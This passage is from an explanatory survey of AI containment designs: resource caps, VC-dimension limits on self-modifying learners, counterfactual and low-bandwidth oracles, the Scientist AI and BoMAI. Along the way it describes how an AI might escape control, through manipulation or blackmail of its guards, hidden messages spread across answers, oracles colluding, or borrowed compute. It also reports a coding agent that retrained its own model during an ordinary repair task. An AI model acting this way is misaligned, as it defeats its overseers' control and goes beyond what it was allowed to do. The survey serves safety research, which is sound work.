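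Many companies cannot make the claim on their own. Lee and colleagues point out that AI applications often rely on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. After such an update, the safety case describes a model that is no longer in use, even though the AI has not changed itself. The company would need its supplier to guarantee a fixed version, or at least to announce changes early enough for the company to run new tests.

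An approved update creates a similar problem, because evidence about the old weights may not apply to the new ones. Lee and colleagues therefore propose safety cases that developers keep revising as test results and monitoring data arrive. Claims about permissions can stay the same after an update, but any claim about the model's behavior needs new evidence. The developer also needs separate claims about memory, instructions and tools, because an agent's own notes can gradually change its behavior a lot even if its weights stay the same.

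## Limits on computing power, memory and model size

Permissions settle who may change a system, but they don't limit how much the system can do with the parts it already has. A model with locked weights becomes far more powerful if it runs on a thousand machines instead of one. The safe-learner proposal therefore restricts resources too. Designers can limit three quantities, each to prevent a different danger:

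- Speed is the number of operations the system performs per second. A limit keeps the system from acting faster than people can follow and intervene.
- Storage is the amount of data the system can keep. A limit stops it from building up a large body of knowledge, such as a copy of an encyclopedia.
- Capacity is a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. A limit keeps the system from choosing a model that fits past examples perfectly but fails on new ones.

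### Young systems under supervision

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle tasks its designers did not foresee, would start out tightly limited even if nobody imposed limits on it. It would have no experience and only the resources its developers had given it. To become dangerous quickly, it would need more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skills. If it learned to read and got internet access, for example, it could draw on vast amounts of knowledge.

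Bieger and colleagues argue that a baby-level AI could not charm its guards into releasing it or hide how intelligent it was. They are replying to a common objection to confining an AI, that a superior mind could do either. Developers could tell if a baby-level system was radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning harmful skills, and even in the boldest forecasts it doesn't go from harmless to threatening in one step. Bieger and colleagues recommend that developers let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and teach it what to value along the way. They prefer this to waiting for a mathematical guarantee of safety, which they consider impossible for a system that learns in an unpredictable world.

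The argument assumes that an AI's early development is slow enough to watch. Large language models go through this stage during training, and they can already read before they have any users. Developers can pause training to test a model, so they can still intervene, but only before release. Resource gathering can also be hard to spot. For example, Irregular's coding agent retrained its own model while carrying out an ordinary request to fix an application.

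### Hardware below the human level

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, would make the limits permanent. They want to hold an AGI at or below the ability of an average person, mainly by restricting its hardware:

- It should perform no more operations per second than a human brain. The estimates they cite for the brain run from about 10⁸ to 10¹⁷, a range of a billion to one.
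- It should have far less storage than a brain, which they think could hold between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ bits. They call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes at the time.
- Its working memory should hold only two or three pointers to stored items, since people can keep only about seven things in mind.
- It should take about as long as a person to process an image, and longer over complicated choices.

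Current models show how hard it is to choose a safe storage limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of a leading open model at about 1 terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits). That is a hundred times the proposed limit but less than 1% of the upper estimate for the brain. A storage cap set at that estimate would allow all of these models.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that counting operations is not enough. The brain evolved for particular tasks and may use wasteful methods, so an AGI could do more with the same number of operations. It could also reason better than any person while working at human speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore want designers to specify its internal processes precisely. They assume that other safeguards will keep it from redesigning its hardware or buying computing power online.

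One proposal for preventing self-modification is to write a rule against it into the program or encrypt the source code. The AI is considered unlikely to talk people into changing its code, because an AI of at most human intelligence would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. This argument is weak, since ordinary people often talk each other into breaking rules.

The paper's conclusion lists more limitations. The design assumes that the first AGI will be a neural network that imitates the brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult and may conflict with corrigibility. A system this constrained may not be generally intelligent, and the approach offers no way to build a safe superintelligence.

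### Whether a cap encourages efficiency

An agent that cannot get more resources has good reason to make better use of those it has. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues) names three basic resources: energy, time and input from the outside world. The paper is mostly advice to designers to build in a drive to use less of each, rather than a finding about every machine with limited resources. The reasoning still applies more widely, because an agent with goals will usually benefit from saving energy or time on one task for use on the next.

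One of their examples is a person who learns to tie shoelaces in ten seconds and, with practice, gets down to three. The brain now handles the same routine in a faster way, although the person has learned no new facts. AERA, the self-programming system described earlier, can do something similar. It looks for chains of its own rules that have proved useful and reliable and compiles them into code that does the same job with less time and working memory.

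An agent can make a speed limit less effective, while still obeying it, by finding methods that need fewer operations. Suppose a cap allows 1 million operations per second and the agent needs 1 million to make a plan, so it makes one plan per second. If it finds a method that needs only 100,000, it can make ten plans per second. The cap strengthens the incentive to look for such methods, because the agent cannot add hardware instead.

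A cap may still limit an agent that becomes more efficient, because compiling a routine speeds it up only once and some problems take a lot of computation whatever the method. But designers can't know in advance how much room for improvement is left. Compilation may also make the agent harder to inspect. Steunebrink and colleagues warn that it can produce "black-box components", although AERA keeps the original rules on disk in case it needs them again. Those copies take up storage, so a cap on time alone would encourage the agent to use more storage.

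A ban on self-modification would make a resource cap more dependable because it would rule out compilation. The agent could still become more efficient through ordinary learning, for instance by finding a smoother way to reach for a cup.

### The set of models an agent can reach

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* includes a theorem about what happens when capacity has no limit. The paper examines how each of five kinds of self-modification affects the models an agent can end up using.

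| What changes | Example | Effect on the models within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Switching to another training method | None, as long as the family of models stays the same |
| Representation | Adding features or a memory to search | Can add models |
| Architecture | Adding layers, a planner or a tool | Can add models |
| Substrate | Moving to another kind of computer | None between ordinary computers, but a machine with too little memory can lose models |
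| Selection procedure | Changing which edits the agent tests and accepts | Mainly filters which models the agent reaches |

The "policy-reachable envelope", or reachable set, combines every family of models the agent could arrive at by following its own rule for accepting changes. The paper measures the set's capacity by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the models in a set can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines can split three well-placed points on a page in all eight ways, but they cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

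According to the theorem, a standard learning guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of the reachable set stays below some fixed number. The guarantee is that, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, there is a number of examples that is enough for the learner to do nearly as well as the best model in the set, and that the same number is enough wherever the examples come from.

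The proof has two halves. If the VC dimension is finite, then with enough examples every model in the set will probably do about as well on new data as on the examples. If it is infinite, however many examples the learner collects, the set may contain a model that fits whatever labels they have, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model will do well on new data.

The limit has to apply to all the models the agent can reach, taken together. A family containing a single model has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move between infinitely many such families may be able to fit any data.

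The paper also describes an agent that destroys its own guarantee. It accepts any change that it can prove will raise its immediate score, which includes a bonus for richer families of models. If there is always a richer family that fits the current evidence at least as well, the agent keeps accepting changes and the VC dimension grows without limit. Without the bonus, the agent might stop expanding, but only a cap would ensure that it did.

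### A worked example with polynomials

One of the paper's examples is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It puts each number *x* into a polynomial, such as w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², and chooses the class by whether the result is positive or negative. The learner can switch training methods, which changes how it searches a family of polynomials, or raise the polynomial's degree (the highest power of *x*) by one, which adds new polynomials to the family.

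A polynomial of degree *d* crosses zero at most *d* times, so it can give alternating labels to at most *d* + 1 points in a row. The VC dimension is therefore *d* + 1.

A formula by Vapnik, which Burges (1998) explains in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, turns this into a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − η, the true error is no larger than the training error plus

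√( [h (ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / l )

where *h* is the VC dimension and *l* is the number of examples. Take 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, so that η is 0.05. For degree 10, *h* is 11 and ln(20,000/11) is about 7.51. The first term is then 11 × 8.51 ≈ 93.6, and the second adds about 4.4. Dividing the total of 98 by 10,000 gives 0.0098, and the square root is about 0.10.

| Degree | Possible gap between training and true error | Highest true error if training error is 2% |
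|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 1.09 | No guarantee |

No error rate can be higher than 1, so the last row guarantees nothing. But with a million examples, the gap for degree 5,000 falls to about 0.19, so designers can safely raise the cap as data accumulates.

These are worst-case figures, and a learner without a guarantee may still do well. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar old one. Its VC dimension is infinite, yet it can perform well. Modern neural networks also do much better than such formulas predict.

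Limiting the number of weights does not necessarily limit a model's capacity. Burges describes a family of classifiers with one adjustable number, α, which classifies *x* by the sign of sin(αx). With enough digits in α, it can give any labels to any number of suitably placed points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

A real computer can store only a limited number of digits. A model that fits in *B* bits can take at most 2^B forms, so the VC dimension is at most *B*. Any hard storage limit therefore satisfies the theorem's condition, but the resulting bound is often too loose to be useful. For 10 gigabytes, *B* is 80 billion, and Vapnik's formula would require more than 200 billion examples to guarantee anything.

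A storage limit can also be too tight. Suppose a learner has to find the whole number at which the right answer changes from no to yes. The possible rules have a VC dimension of only 1, so the task is easy for an ordinary computer. But a machine with one byte of lasting memory has only 256 possible states, so it can't represent most of the rules. The guarantee is only that the result will be close to the best model the machine can represent, which may still be a poor one.

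### Two tests for each change

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes that an agent accept a change only if it passes two tests:

- On a separate set of validation examples, the new model's error must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the improvement the designers require.
- The new family of models must lie inside a set that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension no higher than a chosen cap.

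Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the old model's measured error is 20%. The new model's measured error must then be 15% or less. Even if both measurements are off by the full ε in the new model's favour, the old model's true error is at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%. Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least one percentage point, which limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and the best model under the cap has an error of 5%, the agent can accept at most 15 changes.

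The margin test needs a lot of data. If the designers calculated ε with Vapnik's formula, using polynomials up to degree 10 and 10,000 validation examples, ε would be about 0.10, and a change would have to cut the error by more than 20 percentage points to pass. Lowering ε to 0.02 would take about 340,000 examples.

Developers with a steady supply of fresh data have an easier option than capping capacity. If they test one finished version on 10,000 examples that played no part in choosing it, its measured error will be within about 0.014 of its true error with 95% confidence, whatever its capacity. The cap is most useful when an agent makes many changes and checks them all on the same examples, as a coding agent does when it keeps rewriting itself until it passes a visible set of tests.

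The rule works only if the agent can't weaken the tests, so the tests belong on the list of protected parts. The rule also assumes that all the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. An agent that acts in the world influences what it sees later, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. An agent that changes its tools, memory and code needs one cap on everything those changes make possible together, and nobody yet has a practical way to measure that for a realistic system.

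### Reliable learning and harmless goals

The theorem concerns whether a system learns reliably and does not restrict the system's goals. A program that learns which employees will fall for a fraudulent email could pass both tests at every step, and it would do more damage as its error fell. A system can also be harmless without the guarantee, as a polynomial of degree 5,000 is.

Reliable learning helps safety indirectly. If a system behaves on new cases much as it did during testing, the tests give people some evidence of how it will behave. But this holds only for the behaviour the tests measured, and only while new cases resemble the ones tested.

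### Falling compute needs

Caps on computing power become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives a best guess that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 60 or 16, depending on how the data are averaged.

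Suppose a government caps computing power at exactly the amount needed to train a model with some dangerous ability. If the amount needed fell tenfold each year, after three years the cap would allow 1,000 times what was needed. The factor would be 8 at the low end of Ho's range and 125,000 at the high end.

Small systems may benefit less from this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales. Epoch AI reports that the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when the training run was 30 times larger. But the experiments were small, so the estimates for modern training runs rely on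 extrapolating a long way.

If a system cannot change its own program, better algorithms developed elsewhere make it more capable only when its developers install them. A cap such as 10 gigabytes becomes less effective when they do so, or when someone builds a new system under the same cap, so it needs regular revision. Lowering the cap can also block legitimate research. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the computing power for a single academic experiment in biomedicine could also generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit strict enough to prevent such misuse would stop the experiment too.

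A capped system that does AI research could find better algorithms itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a developer whose chips and human researchers stay fixed. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI can take over research tasks fast enough and also gets more efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does.

This happened in 49% of the simulations. The uncertainty comes mostly from efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the 1 needed for acceleration, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The model leaves out the computing power that training and experiments require, which could slow progress. It also describes a whole developer, so the 49% does not apply to a single confined machine. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a hardware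 cap alone when AI is free to improve AI.

### Borrowed resources

A cap on one machine does not limit what the system uses elsewhere. An agent on a small computer could stay within its limits while sending hard questions to a large model in a data centre. If it had money, it could also rent computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the same money buys about 3.3 times as much after three years.

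A limit on computing power that prevents a system from training a successor may do little to stop it from running a copy of itself on someone else's machines. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), but running it takes only a few.

Caps on training also don't cover abilities that a model gains afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to add abilities with relatively little computing power. A model can use more computing power on each answer or look up information. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, or adjust a finished model using typically less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. Limiting the computing power a model uses per answer would partly address this problem, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that rising efficiency will gradually weaken such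 limits too.

To be effective, a resource limit has to include rented machines, other models and copies of the system in its total. Designers can enforce such a limit only if they also control what the system can access.

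## Restricting an AI to observation and short answers

Designers can limit a system's access by making it an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Nick Bostrom with the name and applies it to superintelligent systems, but designers can restrict weaker ones in the same way.

A trip to the airport shows how an oracle differs from similar systems:

- A tool, such as a route planner, does one kind of calculation on request and leaves the decision to the user.
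- An agent observes its surroundings and acts to achieve a goal, so it might book the taxi itself.
- A predictor estimates how likely something is, such as a 70% chance of arriving by noon.
- An oracle answers whatever the user asks, including which route to take and why.

These categories overlap because the word "oracle" describes what a system is allowed to do, not how it chooses its answers. An oracle may be a predictor that reports what the evidence supports, or an agent whose only actions are its answers. Such an agent will give whichever answer best serves its goal.

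According to an argument summarised in the Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*, every oracle is an optimiser. Few of the things it could believe are correct, so some process must select the correct ones, and that process has a goal. A definition in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) helps to answer this argument: a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing. The spam filter described earlier selects the weights that best fit its labels, but it has no preference about how much spam people send. A system can therefore optimise its beliefs without optimising the outside world, although designers still have to make sure that it does only the former.

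### Why answering seemed safer than acting

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the worry that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals. An oracle, which only answers questions, has fewer ways to do harm if its goals are flawed. If its confinement holds, it can affect the world only through people who read its answers, and they can check an answer or decline to act on it.

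They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. It could use social engineering, manipulating people into doing something they shouldn't. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists bribery, blackmail and false benevolence among the possible methods. An oracle could also give answers that subtly change events until somebody releases it.

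Rewarding an oracle for accuracy does not solve this problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who ask about future risks usually want a warning that leads them to prevent what it describes.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs are meant to work even for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that values escape above everything else and has at least one answer that would free it. Their "counterfactual oracle" can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

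1. The user asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then shows the answer to the user.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is

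R = I × S(F, o)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true figure, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that makes honest answers pay best. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 always scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8. The oracle therefore does best by giving the average it expects in a world where nobody sees its answer. An answer that would persuade its reader to release it earns nothing, because it has a reader only when the reward is zero.

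Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its ordinary profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people saw it. Publishing a forecast of 6 for a company with an ordinary profit of 6, for example, would raise its actual profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts, but not for published ones.

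That remaining error makes the design safe. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to answer 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfect, and publishing it would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using diagrams of what affects what. The actual state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

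The design has several drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. The scoring system must be able to find the right answer on its own and must resist tampering. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. After an erasure, the user must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so users need not lose any real answers.

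The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody received its forecast, which is more useful for some questions than others. Someone deciding whether to reinforce a dam wants to know what will happen if nobody acts. A forecast that the coast road will be clear is less useful, because a driver also needs to know how many others have heard it and might take that road.

### Choosing from a short list

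People can read every answer from Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle", but it can choose answers only from a fixed list. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

Suppose the oracle must name which of ten companies' shares will do best next week. Its reward is (10 − *r*) / 9, where *r* is the rank of the company it named. It gets 1 for naming the best company, 0.67 for the fourth best and 0 for the worst. The design can also handle questions with no measurable right answer. For example, a funder looking for a promising research project could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out in the funder's judgement, which can be entirely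 subjective.

An answer chosen from a list of *n* possible answers carries log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 1,000 carries about 10 bits. One hundred such answers carry about 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text at 8 bits per character. That is enough for a web address and a short instruction to run the program stored there.

An oracle that used all 1,000 bits for a hidden message would have to give many bad answers and lose most of its reward. But it could hide a shorter message while losing little reward. If two answers to each question are about equally good, the choice between them carries one bit, so a hundred questions provide 100 bits, which is more than a strong password needs.

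The list therefore makes one answer safe but not a long series. The series is safe only if the oracle gains nothing from completing a message over several answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require an episodic reward, which depends only on the next answer. They also warn against splitting a question between oracles. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits) and designers trust only messages of up to 5 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and share in the reward for escaping.

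Since people read the answers, this oracle can still make its own forecasts come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which naming an answer doesn't change which answer is best. A question about the shares of a large company may pass this test, but the shares of a tiny company might soar simply because the oracle named the company.

### An AI that explains instead of acting

Both designs are intended to keep the oracle harmless even if it has dangerous goals. The Scientist AI, a proposal led by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is instead meant to have no goals of its own. The 2025 version combines a world model, which produces theories that explain the observed data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

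Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. Removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to calculating probabilities, and leaves out the goals.

The inference machine considers every plausible theory, weighted by how simple the theory is and how well it fits the data. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. Suppose two theories describe a new solvent. The first is two bits shorter, so it starts with four times the weight, but the observations are twice as likely under the second. The final weights are two thirds and one third. If the first theory gives a 1% chance that heating the solvent will cause an explosion and the second gives 40%, the answer is

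(2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 14%

A system that simply trusted the better theory would answer 1%.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a longer safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets two main requirements for training.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, so they may also learn to imitate the goals and deceptions in it. The Scientist AI's training data instead records most text as a fact about who wrote what, and the system separately estimates the probability that the statement is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares this to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

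The second requirement, "consequence invariance", forbids any training signal that depends on what happens when people use the predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its developers may record the results of earlier predictions, but only as observations in the dataset for a later version. They may not even choose between saved versions by their accuracy in use, because this could favour a version that makes its predictions come true. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it learns from new experience only when its developers train another version.

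Before releasing an answer, ordinary code uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of certain harms, compared with giving no answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the code withholds it.

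The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

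These figures are illustrative, and the strength of the result depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. If it took 20 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, all 20 would happen together only once in 10²⁰ cases. But the errors may not be independent, because a single false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could cause all 20. Bengio and colleagues also argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful results, but dangerous predictors could still share some other feature that training favours.

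An optimiser could also be hidden in the predictor's weights. To make hidden reasoning easier to detect, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate claims in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each a probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may encode beliefs that it cannot express in words.

### What exists by late 2026

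Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Changing the data processing is a substantial task. The 2026 safety case states what the processing must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it.

LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, it plans to show its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks other AI systems' actions. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research list, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), studies existing language models. The researchers disturbed the models' internal calculations while the models read one sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models often answered perfectly.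 This suggests that a model might be able to tell when it is in training, which matters for safety tests, but it doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would work.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the safety case a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The evidence for the design is still almost entirely theoretical.

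### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic. They panic whenever a published forecast puts the chance of failure above 50%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then both be correct, so requiring an accurate forecast does not determine which one is published.

A counterfactual oracle would answer 5% if customers stay calm when they see no forecast. In the Scientist AI, the code around the predictor would choose the forecast, and that code must follow explicit rules that people can inspect. If no forecast would stay correct after publication, the code could pick the one that would be closest to correct.

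This objection limits where oracles can be used, but it doesn't defeat the design. The predictor can work without an incentive to steer events, but somebody still has to choose when several different forecasts would each come true if published. In the bank's case the choice is easy. If an election forecast could change the result, whoever writes the rules for choosing it would be influencing the vote, and it may be better to publish nothing.

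### People who act on the answers

An honest answer can still help someone do harm. The Scientist AI's safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The check on answers gives some protection, but it relies on the same predictor. If the data never showed that a chemical was poisonous, the predictor may give a wrong answer about the chemical and also rate that answer as safe to release.

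Short answers can still be dangerous because the user supplies the context. A single "yes" could confirm that a weapon design will work. Answers can also speed up AI development, since people could build a successor the oracle designed. Bengio and colleagues list helping to build smarter AI as one of the Scientist AI's main uses.

The objection shows that only answering questions does not make an oracle harmless, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the oracle itself is not trying to cause harm. An oracle is therefore best suited to users its operators have reason to trust, and to questions whose answers those users can check before acting.

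### A loop that turns answers into actions

A short program can turn an oracle into an agent. The program queries the oracle for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out that action, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the ability to act, and the oracle supplies the intelligence. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that a user could build such a system by accident or on purpose.

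Restricting the AI to a short list of answers would slow the loop without stopping it. The program could present 1,000 possible actions and ask the AI for the number of the best one. Each answer would carry only about 10 bits, but that would be enough to choose the next step, and the program could ask again as soon as it had the result of that step.

The proposed reply is to have the Scientist AI check the questions and answers for risk, backed by security measures and laws. These protections depend on who controls the system. Operators who run the oracle on their own computers can watch for suspicious series of questions and cut off the user. If they publish the weights, anyone can run the predictor without the checks.

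The objection therefore rules out the design as a safeguard for a system that anyone can download and run. The design can still work for an oracle under its operators' control, but only if they restrict what users connect to it.

### The economic pull towards agents

An oracle answers questions and leaves its users to act on the answers. If a task takes 1,000 steps and a person spends one minute reading and carrying out each answer, the task takes nearly 17 hours. An agent can carry out the same steps without waiting for anyone. Companies therefore have good reason to prefer agents, or to write software that carries out an oracle's answers and feeds the results back to it.

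Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that commercial and military competition selects for more autonomous AI systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars. They hope that a safer way to get many of the same benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on rules for the most dangerous systems. They also propose the Scientist AI as a guardrail for the agents that companies build anyway.

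A guardrail could be useful without replacing agents, but its developer would still have to compete partly on capability. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. LawZero, which started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, would have to keep up with the leading AI companies or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves. LawZero is also researching agentic extensions of its predictor, which the current safety case does not cover.

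This objection greatly narrows the role an oracle is likely to have, though it does not affect whether an oracle is safe. Oracles could serve well in forecasting and some scientific work, where an answer is all that is needed. Elsewhere, an oracle is more likely to become one component of a system that acts.

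## A confined learner with a mathematical safety proof

A system that acts on long-term goals has reasons to escape confinement. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a learner, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that pursues rewards but gains nothing from events outside its room. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world.

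BoMAI is myopic because it optimizes only for the rewards of the current episode, a session with a fixed number of steps. It also fits the safe-learner proposal closely, because its beliefs change with experience while its rules for updating them, making plans and asking for help stay the same.

### The room and the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer with no network connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply, also of limited length, and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator wants a plan for a cancer experiment, for example, a vague first draft might earn 0.3 and a better one 0.8. BoMAI chooses its texts to maximize its total reward for the episode.

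The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

The argument for safety has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
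3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Changing the outside world therefore does nothing to increase them.

An ordinary reward-seeking agent could gain from taking control of whatever determines its rewards, but any power useful to BoMAI lies inside the room. The operator is there to score work that people don't know how to score automatically, such as a research proposal, and not as a safety measure. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks. BoMAI can also learn from every answer the operator reads, unlike the counterfactual oracle described earlier, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

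### Learning from the operator and a mentor

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models, programs that predict the operator's next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each model has a prior weight, its probability before any evidence. After every reply, BoMAI applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability the model gave to what happened and then rescaling. The Scientist AI weighs its theories in much the same way but averages their predictions, whereas BoMAI picks the single most probable model at the start of each episode and plans as though it were true. In the earlier solvent example, BoMAI would plan on a 1% chance of an explosion rather than the averaged 14%.

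A planner that values only the current episode has no reason to experiment for the sake of later ones. BoMAI therefore relies on a second person, the mentor, who chooses all the actions in some episodes. Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it would expect to learn from the mentor's actions and their results. It hands over control with probability

p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the expected information gain and η is a constant that the designers choose. Letting the agent explore by itself would be dangerous. Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion with prizes for useful comments, explains that a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone, just to check whether that earned a high reward.

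BoMAI needs the mentor less and less. Let p be the probability that the mentor takes over an episode. Cohen and colleagues proved that the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value, because a learner that starts with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. So p cannot stay at 1% forever, since adding 0.0001 infinitely often gives an infinite sum. It could fall as 1/*i*, where *i* is the episode number. The mentor would then take over only about 14 times in the first million episodes.

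### Doing at least as well as the mentor

According to the main performance theorem, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. In symbols, with probability 1,

lim inf (as i → ∞) of [V_BoMAI(i) − V_mentor(i)] ≥ 0

Here V is the average reward that BoMAI or the mentor would earn in episode *i* in the real environment, given everything that has happened before. The "lim inf" means that BoMAI can do worse than the mentor for a while, but for any margin, such as 0.01, it falls short by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

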